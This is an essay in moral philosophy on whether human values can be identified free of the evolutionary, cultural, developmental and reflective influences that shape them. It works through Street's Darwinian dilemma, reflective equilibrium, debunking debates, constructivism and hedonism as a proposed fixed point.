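# Whether human values can be read cleanly when everything that forms them shapes everything else

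## What it would mean to read human values cleanly

Human values are the concerns and standards by which people decide what is good, what is worth pursuing and what they owe one another. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to identify these values through argument, surveys, experiments and observation. All of them face the same difficulty, because whatever gives a person her values also gives her the means of examining them. Natural selection, culture, upbringing, her own thinking and the wording of the question all influence her answer and one another. The many proposed solutions include ideal rational reflection, studies of infants and twins and, more recently, the statistics of language models. Whether any of them works depends a good deal on what it is meant to achieve.

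A *preference* is a disposition to choose one thing over another, shown in behaviour or in answers about what one would choose. An *evaluative judgement* is a belief that something is good, bad, right or obligatory. A *value* is a concern, more settled than either, that organises many preferences and judgements and that a person would usually cite to defend them. A smoker's preference for a cigarette can conflict with both his judgement that he ought not to smoke and the value he places on living to see his grandchildren grow up.

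Researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what "values" means, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values. The second figure is high partly because the sample grew out of four well-known papers on training AI systems with human feedback, which works on preferences by design. The first figure is somewhat uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defines value. Even with these caveats, the confusion is common enough to matter, because a method that reads only preferences would lead us to conclude that a smoker values cigarettes.

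### Five layers, and why their order does not help

The *layers* are the processes that form a person's values. Natural selection shaped the nervous systems with which people feel hunger, fear and attachment. Culture supplies languages, customs, institutions and stories, which pass between generations without genetic change. Upbringing and learning make up a person's own history, including her parents, her school and what earned her praise. Through reflection, she thinks her values over and revises some of them. The last layer is the situation in which somebody asks about her values, including the wording of the question and who is listening. The word "layer" is imperfect because it suggests a fixed stack, while these processes keep acting on one another.

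Selection and culture act on each other. Human infants are biologically helpless for years, so every society needs some arrangement about who feeds and guards them. Culture affected selection where people kept herds and drank milk. Adults who could digest lactose had an advantage there, and the genetic variants that let them do so became common among the herders' descendants. Digesting milk is not a value, but the same mechanism could work on temperament. Evidence for that is much harder to get.

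Upbringing shapes reflection. The British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that a person's reflection on her own dispositions "must at the same time be expressive of them". A girl whose parents treated promises as sacred will count broken promises among her clearest examples of wrongdoing when she later asks whether promises matter. Reflection also shapes culture. In the eighteenth century, some Quakers reasoned their way to the view that nobody may own another person, then persuaded their meetings. The meetings made it a rule, and later Quaker children grew up with the rule and hardly needed the argument.

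If the influences on human values ran only one way, say from selection to culture to upbringing to reflection, reading those values would be slow but possible. An investigator could start with the first layer, which the later ones hadn't affected, and use each layer as a fixed reference for the next. When the layers influence one another, she has no fixed reference, because any layer she picks has already been partly shaped by the ones she wants to check.

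Some of this influence is harmless. A geometry teacher influences her pupils' belief in Pythagoras' theorem by showing them a proof. Influence becomes *contamination* when the process behind it has no connection with what makes the value correct, or with what makes it the person's own. Loops are a problem because contamination can reach the value and the tool for checking it by the same route.

Every loop of influence becomes a chain when it is spread out in time. Herding in one century affects the genes of a later one, and no event causes itself. Equations for mutual influence can use this ordering, but investigators would need a record of each layer at each stage, and for most of human history nobody recorded what people valued. Investigators mostly have a late cross-section, taken after the layers had been acting on one another for a very long time.

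### A mother and a stranger's child

Take a mother who believes that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger. Which layer does that belief come from?

Natural selection could partly explain a mother's belief that she owes it to her own children to provide for them, since parents who fed their offspring left more descendants than parents who did not. But selection most plausibly explains a readiness to be moved by her child's crying, and her belief contains more than that. It includes the idea of *owing*, which is different from wanting. It includes a view about who counts as her own, and societies differ over stepchildren, foster children and nephews. It also includes some notion of what a parent has to provide, which might be a meal or school fees. Those parts seem to come from culture.

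She may hold the belief so fiercely because of how her own parents treated her. She may also have thought about it. Perhaps she once read an argument that a hungry child has the same claim on her however far away the child is, found it compelling, and returned to her old view with reservations. She will probably express the belief more strongly at her daughter's hospital bed than in a seminar on famine relief.

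So there may be no answer to what share of a person's value comes from each layer. Williams draws a comparison with language. He notes that the capacity to learn a language is innate, yet no child learns one without exposure to a particular language, which is a cultural product. Nobody can say what percentage of a woman's Portuguese is innate, because she would have none without both the capacity and the exposure. This is *interaction*: the effect of one layer depends on the state of another, so their contributions do not simply add. Why she holds a value more firmly than her sister does is a different question, and it may well have an answer.

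A complete history of the belief would not show whether it is true either, although some philosophers think the history bears heavily on that question. The best-known example is Sharon Street's argument from natural selection.

### Four things "clean" can mean

People who hope to read such a belief cleanly may be hoping for quite different things:

- An *unshaped* reading is one that no layer has influenced.
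- A *separated* reading gives the amount that each layer contributed.
- A *robust* reading stays the same when one varies the layers or the methods.
- An *authoritative* reading settles which values ought to count.

It is tempting to think that whoever has one of these is well on the way to the rest. A few cases suggest otherwise.

Suppose a random brain injury leaves a man convinced that he owes most to left-handed people. This conviction didn't come from natural selection, his parents or any argument. The example is not quite pure, because his idea of owing came from somewhere, but a pure example is hard to invent. His conviction is about as unshaped as a conviction could be, yet nobody would let it decide anything. It isn't robust either, since a slightly different injury would have made him favour redheads.

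Suppose researchers could completely separate the parts of the mother's belief, tracing the pull she feels to selection and her conviction that the pull amounts to a debt to her upbringing. They would then have a separated reading of a belief that the layers had shaped throughout. The division might be different in another society, and the mother could still be unsure whether she owes her child more after reading the researchers' full report.

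Investigators can check robustness more often than any other property, so it is the one they are most likely to overrate. Suppose mothers everywhere give the same answer in surveys and interviews, and also act on it. The agreement might mean that the answer is right, or equally that selection for the care of offspring shaped every measurement. Using different methods protects against the flaws of any one method, but not against a cause that affects all the results.

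Authority can also come without the other properties. A patient writes down which treatments she would refuse if she lost the power to speak. Her religion and her father's death have shaped the document, and the wording of the form probably has too. No one has sorted out these influences, and she might have ticked other boxes a month later. Yet the document settles which of her values count, at least for the doctors. One may dispute whether it *should* have that authority, but the dispute would be about consent and respect, and a better account of what influenced her would not end it.

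### When no amount of data would decide

Sometimes a reading fails because the data could never have delivered it. A quantity is *identifiable* when no two different values of it would produce the same data. Two lines of arithmetic show the idea:

- x + y = 10. Here x could be 3 or 9 or anything else, so x is not identifiable.
- x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. Here x can only be 7, so x is identifiable.

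Suppose the mother's conviction has a strength of 10 and, as a simplification, that this is the sum of x, the part selection contributed, and y, the part upbringing contributed. Measuring the total with better instruments, or ten thousand times over, doesn't help the investigator find x. That takes a second equation, which must come from a different kind of observation or from an assumption. An assumption is much easier to make, and it is easy to forget having made it.

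The total in the first line is identifiable even though its parts are not, so a reading can be precise and repeatable without separating the two influences. If the influences multiply instead of adding, even knowing that x is 7 and y is 3 gives no sensible way to say how much of their product, 21, is due to x.

### The lever, the view from nowhere and the ship

Philosophers have long wanted a clean standpoint, outside the thing they want to judge. This is sometimes called an *Archimedean point*, after the legend that Archimedes offered to move the earth if given a lever and a firm place to stand.

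In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) observes that an economic system creates people's wants as well as satisfying them. This raises the question of how a theory built on what people want can judge the system that made them want it. His answer is a thought experiment, the *original position*, in which people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, talents or particular aims. They know only that they want "primary goods", such as liberty and income, which people want whatever else they want. Rawls claims that principles chosen in this way are "not at the mercy, so to speak, of existing wants and interests".

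This is mainly a claim to robustness, out of the four properties, and the claim to authority depends on it. The principles should stay the same even if the society changes and its members come to want other things. Rawls does not claim that the principles are unshaped. He grants that the theory of primary goods rests on psychological premises that may be false, and he does not present the original position as ethically neutral. He also expects to adjust the description of the choice until its results match his considered judgements.

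Norman Daniels (1980), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Archimedean Points*, takes up the complaint that someone has rigged the social contract to return the moral judgements people held before they entered it. If those judgements came from one society's way of bringing up children, the contract gives no independent standpoint from which to assess them. Daniels replies that a philosopher may find the conditions of the choice by working backwards from the preferred principles, but must still show why those conditions are acceptable. That seems right, but showing this will draw on further convictions, which also have a history. Daniels himself says that considered judgements are open to charges of bias, historical accident and ideology.

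Williams uses "Archimedean point" in a more demanding sense. He means a commitment that even a person with no interest in ethics has, merely because he acts rationally. By thinking it through, that person would see that he was mistaken to stand outside ethical life. Williams looks for such a commitment in Aristotle's account of a good human life and in Kant's account of rational agency, and finds it in neither. He sees no reason to expect that the best theory of human nature would endorse a virtuous person's outlook, as Aristotle could assume. A modern agent can discover that her outlook is "only one of many that are equally compatible with human nature".

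Williams also warns that someone who tries to think about the world as though he had none of his dispositions will probably find that he can no longer tell what anything is worth, including those dispositions. Without her attachment, her training and her notion of a debt, the mother would have nothing left with which to judge her belief. If Williams is right, an unshaped reading would be empty even if somebody managed to get one. His argument does not count against separated or robust readings, since he allows that a person can also look at her dispositions from outside.

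Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gave the hope its other famous name. For Nagel, objectivity comes in degrees. A person steps back from her position, forms a picture of the world that includes her and that position, and can then step back again. From far enough away, the mother is one parent among many, and nothing in the picture marks out her child. But Nagel thought that some reasons refer essentially to the person who has them, including obligations to one's own children, so he did not conclude that her special reason to care for the child is an illusion. Williams had a related ideal for science, but not for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes it as an "absolute conception", a representation of the world "as it is anyway" that would include and explain all other representations.

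The rival picture has no firm ground. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and social scientist, compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock. He was writing about science, where he thought even reports of observation were open to revision. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he also thought that people working within a historical practice always find some stable Archimedean points, inherited or constructed. Applied to values, the picture allows a person to examine any of her convictions while relying on the others.

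Rawls shares this view. Near the end of his book, he describes justification as the mutual support of many considerations and credits the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had enthusiastically adopted Neurath's image.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock, not at sea. That is presumably true of ships. For values, the closest worry is that the same flaw has spread to all of them, like rot in every plank. The mother can test her belief against what she thinks about friendship, loyalty and the claims of strangers, and find that these views all fit together, but they would fit just as well if one village's idea of the family had shaped them all.

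## Whether reflection can filter out the influences on our values

The mother tests her belief about her own child against her other convictions, as most moral philosophers would advise, but this test is worth little if a single cause has influenced all of those convictions. Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection is such a cause. She is arguing against *value realism*, the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist thinks that Hitler was morally depraved, and would have been even if everyone had admired him after reflection.

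Street thinks that realists, given what biologists know, have to say that our values are mistaken. Her aim is to give people a reason to reject realism, not to convince them of that. As part of her case, she argues that reflection cannot filter out the influences on our values, and this argument matters whether or not one accepts realism.

### Street's dilemma

The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's basic evaluative tendencies. These are wordless pulls to experience one thing as calling for another, as an infant's cry calls for help.
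2. Those tendencies strongly influenced the judgements that people now put into words and think about.
3. A value realist must therefore say whether this influence bears any relation to the independent truths she believes in.
4. If it bears none, only an extraordinary coincidence could have made most of our evaluative judgements true, so most of them are probably false.
5. If it does bear some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and biologists have a better one.
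6. So the realist must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or a bad piece of science.

Street argues for the influence of selection mainly by comparing judgements that people widely make with judgements they could have made instead.

| Circumstance | Common judgement | Reversed judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An act would help one survive | This counts in favour of it | This counts against it |
| An act would benefit a relative | This counts in favour of it | This counts against it |
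| One's own child and a stranger need help | One owes more to the child | One owes more to the stranger |
| Somebody has treated one well | Treat him well in return | Harm him in return |
| Somebody is altruistic | Admire and reward him | Dislike and punish him |
| Somebody has harmed one on purpose | Shun or punish him | Seek him out and reward him |

Creatures who made the reversed judgements would have walked off cliffs and attacked their own young, so they would have left few descendants. Street explains family feeling using the theory of kin selection, which says that helping relatives spreads copies of one's own genes. She explains gratitude and resentment using the theory of reciprocal altruism, which says that helping those who help back benefits the helper. She adds that chimpanzees seem to have some of the same inclinations, such as wanting to help another chimpanzee who has groomed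 them.

People don't inherit judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Street thinks differences in such judgements come mostly from culture, upbringing and the like, so natural selection influences them indirectly. But she argues that if the wordless tendencies we do inherit had been very different, our judgements would have been too. If humans had evolved like lions, a man might feel that circumstances demanded killing another man's infants, and human morality would probably reflect that.

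The table is good evidence that adaptive judgements are common, but weaker evidence about why they are common. Street chose the examples herself. A society that taught its members to harm their benefactors would probably fall apart, so culture could have produced much of the same pattern. Russ Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, points out that nobody knows whether people hold these beliefs *because* the beliefs are adaptive. Street is sceptical about the details and asks only what would follow if the outline were right.

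The uncertainty matters less because the argument doesn't need natural selection in particular. Street says any causal influence would work, provided it is extensive and its best scientific explanation doesn't refer to independent evaluative truths. Culture and upbringing may well meet both conditions.

### Two explanations of the same judgement

A realist who says that selection and evaluative truth are related would naturally propose what Street calls the *tracking account*, on which our ancestors did better because they could recognise evaluative truths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a similar idea to Street, that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed.

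Street prefers the *adaptive link account*, in which evaluative judgements link circumstances to responses, much as a Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it or a hand jerks back from a hot surface. The difference is that people can think about their judgements and change them. Someone who judges that she should repay help will tend to repay it. If doing so leads to more surviving children, the judgement will spread whether or not it is true.

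Both accounts say that the mother's belief helped her ancestors to reproduce. The tracking account adds that it helped because it was true, which is hard to make sense of. An animal that doesn't notice a fire gets burned. If an animal doesn't notice an independent truth about what parents owe their young, it presumably neglects them and leaves fewer descendants, but the neglect explains the fewer descendants without any appeal to the truth.

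The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. The adaptive link account can easily explain this if helping one's own group meant helping relatives and people likely to return the favour. Someone who thinks the tendency is morally wrong can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw the truth. The tracking account's only explanation for why nobody judges that purple things deserve to be screamed at is that they don't deserve it.

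Some realists identify evaluative facts with natural facts, which an animal could certainly benefit from noticing. Street replies that these realists would have to use their existing evaluative judgements to decide which natural facts these are, so the problem returns. Other realists say that moral insight could be a by-product of other abilities, as the capacity for astrophysics surely is. Street finds this as unlikely as the human eye being a by-product, since grasping independent evaluative truths would take a highly specialised ability. This second reply is weaker, because if ordinary reasoning were enough to grasp those truths, the coincidence would be much smaller.

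### Contaminated tools

Suppose the realist denies any relation between selection and evaluative truth. Street compares this realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets wind and tide decide the boat's course. The boat may reach Bermuda, but only by luck. The obvious reply is that sailors can steer, just as people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them, as the Quakers did when they came to oppose slavery.

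Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it lets people stand apart from their judgements and sort the true ones from the false, "as if with the aid of some uncontaminated tool". To assess one evaluative judgement, a person has to rely on other evaluative judgements.

The usual name for this method is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from Rawls. A person starts with the judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever she finds less credible, and continues until everything fits. In the wider version that Daniels defends, she also considers theories about people and societies. She may revise any of these judgements, principles and theories, but not all of them at once.

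Suppose the mother accepts the principle that a hungry child's claim to her help doesn't depend on how far away the child is. The principle conflicts with her belief that she owes more to her own child. She might reject the principle, or decide that her child's special claim covers meals and schooling but not a pony. Either way, she has to judge whether the principle or the belief seems more credible, and the layers that gave her the belief also influenced how credible each seems.

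Street concludes that if people started from mostly false judgements, then in reflecting they have used mostly false judgements to assess other mostly false ones, and there is no reason to expect that to lead to the truth.

Reflection can reveal when one of a person's judgements conflicts with the rest, but it won't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

Reflection can also draw on knowledge of ordinary facts, which Street doesn't regard as contaminated. A man who refuses to help his neighbours because he thinks they poisoned the well can discover that nobody poisoned it. Much moral reform may work this way. But the discovery doesn't change his view that poisoners deserve no help. It corrects judgements that rest on false beliefs and leaves the more basic ones as they were.

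Street thinks her objection applies to ethics but not to physics, even though scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs. In her view, the tracking account is correct for beliefs about fires, cliffs and predators. Science could therefore start from roughly right judgements about such things, and reflection could test other beliefs against them.

### The search for a better starting point

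The philosopher William FitzPatrick has much more confidence in reflection. Noah McKay (2023) describes FitzPatrick's view, then argues against it, in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*. FitzPatrick accepts that evolution supplied the raw materials of moral thought, but he thinks trained reflection follows its own standards and can become independent of its origins, as it does in mathematics. A thoughtful person asked why the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong will say that it is cruel and demeaning and deprives them of basic human goods. According to FitzPatrick, she believes it is wrong because she has grasped those reasons, so the wrongness itself helps explain her belief.

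McKay asks where she got her idea of what counts as a reason. If she got it by reflecting, that earlier reflection needed a starting point too. At some point she must have relied on a sense of good and bad that came before reflection and was shaped by evolution. FitzPatrick suggests that emotional experience and the right emotional training could put people in touch with moral facts. McKay answers that our emotional dispositions are as much a product of evolution as anything else is, and that we would already need some moral knowledge to tell which training is right.

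McKay compares the situation to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Careful thought won't make the data accurate. The scientist might correct the data with knowledge from another source, but McKay says we have no other source in ethics.

McKay seems right that reflection needs a starting point. The comparison with the laboratory is less convincing, because the scientist must have discovered that his data are bad by comparing them with something. If we have nothing to compare our ethical intuitions with, it is unclear how anyone could have discovered that they are bad.

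A realist could try to find moral beliefs that natural selection never influenced and use them to check the others. Shafer-Landau calls this the "Natural Reply". It works only if such beliefs exist, we can identify them, and we have good reason to hold them. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes purely formal ones, such as the belief that whatever is better than the second-best of three options is also better than the worst. That belief may well be free of evolutionary influence, but it won't help anyone decide what they owe other people.

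It is harder to rule out evolutionary influence on beliefs with more content. Shafer-Landau notes that kindness to small animals and concern for future generations don't look adaptive, but concedes that selection may have produced them indirectly. For example, kindness to kittens could be the impulse to protect babies, triggered by other creatures with large eyes.

According to McKay, a cultural origin wouldn't help much either, because ideas also compete, and they can spread whether or not they are true. A religion that forbids contraception tends to gain members through births, and people who feel obliged to impose their way of life on others sometimes succeed. Even belief in equal access to education may have spread because it made societies richer.

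McKay then argues that if selection had not shaped a moral intuition at all, that would be a reason to doubt it. Capacities that give us true beliefs, such as eyesight, became common because they helped their owners survive and reproduce. An intuition with no such history would be true only by chance, like the brain-injured man's conviction that he owes most to left-handed people. If this is right, a reading of our values that selection had not shaped would be of no use to a realist, even if she could get one.

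Another proposal, from Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo, would avoid intuitions altogether. They argue that some moral claims, such as "cruelty is wrong", are true because of the concepts they contain. McKay objects that we can know from the concept of a mermaid that mermaids have tails, but not that mermaids exist. Similarly, someone could know that cruelty is wrong by definition and still wonder whether anything is cruel in that sense.

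### What would show that our values are mistaken

Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, thinks the debunkers have not made clear what they are asking for. They could mean that a person should give up any belief she has no independent reason to trust, or that she should give up a belief when she has good reason to think it mistaken.

A demand for independent reasons to trust our beliefs would undermine far more than ethics. People can check what they see against what they hear and touch. But if they had to set aside everything they had learned through the senses, they would have nothing left to check perception with. They would also have to set aside biology, including the evolutionary account that the debunking argument relies on.

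A debunker needs evidence of error. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, contrasts a sceptic who says that all your senses might be deceiving you with an optometrist whose tests suggest that you are colour-blind. Only the optometrist has evidence of error, and Vavova thinks a good debunking argument should resemble the optometrist's diagnosis.

In this case the evidence would have to show that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones. Most people would agree that they do, but they agree because of their moral beliefs. For example, they think racial discrimination is wrong, although suspicion of people who looked different may once have been adaptive. If a debunker tells them to set aside *all* their moral beliefs, they lose this reason too. They could not then rule out that morality is only about survival and reproduction, in which case selection would have led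 them to true moral beliefs.

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova turns this into a dilemma for the debunker. If people may rely on some of their moral beliefs when they answer the debunker, they can use those beliefs to correct the rest. If they may not rely on any, they cannot tell whether selection led them towards the truth or away from it, so they have no evidence that they are mistaken.

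Shafer-Landau offers an apparent counterexample. A man announces that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish, a number he took from the American trade deficit. We can dismiss his belief without having any idea how many fish there are. Vavova discusses a similar case, in which someone tries to identify the nineteenth American president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She replies that we can dismiss the result only because we already know a good deal about presidents, including that hats have no influence on who they were. We also know enough about fish and trade deficits to see that the two numbers are unrelated. A debunker would need comparable knowledge about value to say that selection is as irrelevant to it as the hat is to the presidency.

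This is a good answer to the claim that our values are *probably* mostly false. It doesn't give a reason to think they are mostly true, and Vavova doesn't claim it does. Someone who hoped reflection would yield an authoritative reading of human values, in the realist's sense, still doesn't know whether it can.

### Survival is good, so all is well

Vavova describes attempts by two realists, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg, to supply the missing reason. Enoch assumes that survival is, on the whole, good. Selection pushed people towards judgements that promote survival, so on this assumption it also pushed them towards judgements that are roughly true. Wielenberg assumes that creatures with our advanced cognitive capacities have rights. Believing that one has rights requires such capacities, so anyone who believes it is correct. Philosophers call these *third-factor* explanations because a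 third thing, such as survival, connects the judgements selection favoured with the evaluative truth.

If survival is good, Enoch has shown that the match between our values and the truth needn't be a coincidence. Explanations like this can show how a realist could be right without begging the question. But they do beg the question when used as evidence that she is right, because selection would have led us to judge that survival is good whether or not it is.

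Street imagines humans who evolved more like social insects and valued an individual's survival only for its benefit to the community. A philosopher among them could take Enoch's argument, replace "survival" with "the success of the colony", and conclude that selection had led her kind to the truth as well. Any species could use the same argument to reassure itself about its values, whatever they were.

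We have to use our senses to check our senses, but those checks can still show that our senses are wrong. People reach for a glass and miss it, and optometrists find colour blindness. By contrast, it is hard to see what result would have shown Enoch that survival wasn't good.

### Constructivism

Street's own solution is to give up the assumption that evaluative truths are independent of us. According to *constructivism*, the evaluative judgements that are true for a person are those that follow from her own evaluative attitudes. In the version Street uses as her example, the mother has a reason to favour her child if she would still judge that she does in reflective equilibrium.

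This removes the coincidence, because selection helped to give people their attitudes, and the truth about what they have reason to do depends on those attitudes. So it is no surprise that selection would have led people to think, correctly, that breaking one's leg is bad. Street takes the same view even of pain, whose badness she thinks depends on the sufferer's reaction to it. On this view, the influence of selection is not a source of error, because there is no independent truth for it to lead people away from.

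This view implies that other creatures could have very different values without making any mistake, which many people will find harder to accept than a coincidence. If a male of a species like Street's imagined lion-men still approved of killing another male's infants after learning and reflecting as much as he could, a constructivist of this kind would have to say that he has reason to do it. She could still condemn him by her own values and try to stop him, but she couldn't say that he had overlooked anything.

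Street's own theory might also be a product of contaminated thinking. She replies that an alien with quite different values could reach constructivism by the same reasoning, so the theory doesn't depend on human values. But she assumes that the alien would share our standards for what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. She admits that this complicates matters, because she thinks a similar Darwinian argument applies to realism about those standards.

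Vavova doubts that giving up realism is an easy way to escape the debunker's challenge. She says the challenge applies to anyone who thinks morality is about more than spreading one's genes, as most antirealists do. This seems right about particular judgements, since a constructivist may well find that selection left her with a prejudice that the rest of her values condemn. But the challenge doesn't show that her values as a whole could be mostly false, because they are the standard by which she judges what is false.

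### What still counts as contamination

Shafer-Landau uses tinted glasses as a simple example of a distorting influence. People know the glasses distort because they know what colours things have without them. Likewise, calling an influence on someone's values contamination requires some view about what makes those values correct or her own. That view is itself an evaluative judgement, so nobody can rely on it to claim that every evaluative judgement is contaminated.

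Debunking arguments that target only some of our beliefs can be good ones. Vavova cites studies in which people judged otherwise identical CVs more favourably when the name at the top was stereotypically white. Most employers accept that a name has nothing to do with how well someone would do a job, so they can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether natural selection or their upbringing caused it. Vavova concludes that debunking arguments tend to get weaker as they attack more of what we believe. She draws a parallel with disagreement. If a friend who shares most of your moral views disagrees with you about abortion, that should worry you more than the disagreement of a psychopath who rejects them all.

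A constructivist can accept all of this and still recognise many distortions. The man who thought his neighbours had poisoned the well was mistaken by his own standards, and so is someone who favours his own group but would stop if he thought it through. She can probably also count influences on the thinking itself, such as exhaustion or flattery, as distortions if the person would reject the conclusions they led him to. But she can't object to a value merely because of where it came from.

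This makes a thorough upbringing a problem for the constructivist. Parents might teach a girl that obedience is the highest virtue and that good people don't dwell on doubts. As an adult, she might examine this belief, find that it agrees with everything else she values, and keep it. The constructivist could say that the belief is true for the woman and that nothing has gone wrong. Or the constructivist could require that people acquire their starting values in an acceptable way, but would then have to say what makes a way acceptable. The woman's own values can't provide that standard, because they all support obedience.

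## Pleasure, impartial concern and agency as proposed fixed points

The woman who grew up to prize obedience could examine that value properly if she had even one conviction she could trust regardless of how her parents had raised her. Philosophers have proposed several: that pleasure is good and pain is bad, that everyone's good matters equally, and that anyone who acts at all must accept certain norms. People who defend pleasure or equal concern often rely on the case against our other values. That case must be strong enough to discredit those values without also discrediting the one they defend.

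### Looking inward at pleasure

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, recommends giving up every moral belief except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. He starts with an argument for complete moral scepticism and then makes one exception:

1. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions.
2. Moral truths are objective, so in every such disagreement at least one side is wrong. There must therefore be a great deal of moral error.
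3. When a subject contains that much error, people should keep only the beliefs they formed by a reliable process.
4. The usual ways of forming moral beliefs are not reliable. Reflective equilibrium doesn't help, because it tests beliefs against others that people should also give up.
5. Looking inward at one's own experience is reliable, and it shows that pleasure is good.
6. So people should keep that belief and drop the rest.

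Sinhababu illustrates how deep the disagreement goes with a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks people's values often shape their beliefs about the facts, so that someone who already believes men should rule will easily believe that women are less rational. If he is right, learning the facts will correct fewer values than one might expect. He admits that he can't say exactly how much disagreement the argument needs.

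His exception relies on *phenomenal introspection*, or attending to what an experience is like. It doesn't cover introspection about motives, which psychologists have found unreliable. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher known for doubting introspection, grants that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, and Sinhababu thinks someone having a massage can notice in the same way that her experience is good. When he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again.

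This gives Sinhababu an answer to Street, who thought that grasping independent evaluative truths would take an ability too specialised to be a by-product of something else. His account requires only the ordinary ability to know what one is experiencing. Selection presumably favoured this ability, since an animal that was wrong about its own experiences would form useless beliefs about its surroundings.

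However, introspection may not reveal value. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, distinguishes noticing that one is in pain, or what the pain is like, from noticing that it is bad. Natural selection could have made people accurate about their pain, yet given them the belief that it is bad for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the belief is true. The lemon example doesn't settle this, because "bright" only describes an experience, whereas "good" might only describe how the massage feels or might mean that there is a reason to bring the experience about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that if value is something beyond pleasure, direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't give anyone access to value.

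Sinhababu replies that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O, so there is no extra thing. But he concedes that a person might feel pleasure without being in a position to know that it is goodness, just as a person can see water without being in a position to know that it is H2O. To close this gap, he suggests that feelings such as hope and delight represent goodness by sharing its pleasant character, much as sympathetic sadness represents a friend's sadness. He leaves the defence of that view for another occasion, so the most important step in his argument has the least support.

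Sinhababu also has to explain why some people judge certain pleasures bad. Someone who feels guilty about sex may also think its pleasure bad, and he attributes this judgement to the guilt and not to introspection. That may be true, but he needs a way to tell which process produced a judgement without relying on whether he agrees with it.

### Whether pain is a sensation or a dislike

Street anticipated that realists would appeal to pain, and she answers with a second dilemma about what pain is. She considers only whether a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, which is the easiest case for a realist.

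Suppose first that pain is simply the kind of sensation that goes with cuts and broken bones. A creature could, in principle, enjoy that sensation. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like it. He might reasonably see losing the sensation as a small drawback of letting the leg heal. A realist would have to say that he is mistaken and that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. Natural selection also easily explains why animals dislike such sensations, whether or not the sensations are bad, so the realist faces the original Darwinian dilemma again.

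Now suppose that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feels an unreflective urge to avoid or stop it. The patient on the miracle drug is then no longer in pain, which sounds right. Some real patients report after certain drugs or operations that they still feel the sensation but it no longer bothers them. On this definition, though, pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's attitude to it, and Street's realist wanted something that is bad independently of all such attitudes. Street thinks a parallel argument works for pleasure.

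Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that Street treats four different states as though they were one. A woman who has burnt her hand might be in all of them:

| State | In the woman with the burn |
|---|---|
| Dislike | The sensation distresses her |
| Motivation | She feels an urge to pull her hand away |
| Belief about reasons | She thinks she has a reason to cool the hand |
| Belief about value | She thinks the sensation is bad |

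Beliefs can't be necessary for pain, since animals without concepts can suffer. Dislike may well be necessary, but Skarsaune argues that realists never claimed value was independent of dislike. Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel, two leading realists, both treat some reaction of this kind as part of what pain is. When they call its badness objective, they mean that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. A man in agony who judged that his pain wasn't bad would usually be wrong.

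Skarsaune seems right about what most realists mean, and the dilemma does not refute that kind of realism. But the dilemma limits what pain can offer as a fixed point. Selection helped to determine which things people find painful, so a list of those things would reflect its influence. At most, the general claim that suffering is bad for the sufferer would escape suspicion.

Skarsaune also explains why the influence of selection on our pleasures might not undermine our evaluative beliefs. Selection made people enjoy nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing in their group, and people came to value these things because they enjoyed them. If pleasure is usually good, these things are usually good because they give pleasure, so selection would have made them good as well as leading people to believe they are. If pleasure is *not* usually good, or pain not usually bad, a great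 many of our evaluative beliefs are false whatever selection did. People would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that a happy day at the beach is better than a boring one at the office.

Skarsaune's argument doesn't depend on which of these is true, so, as Kahane points out, it offers no direct defence of the belief that pain is bad. It resembles David Enoch's argument from the goodness of survival, but probably has a better starting point. Street's insect-like humans could value the colony's success instead of survival, but suffering is harder to replace, since any creature that suffers dislikes it.

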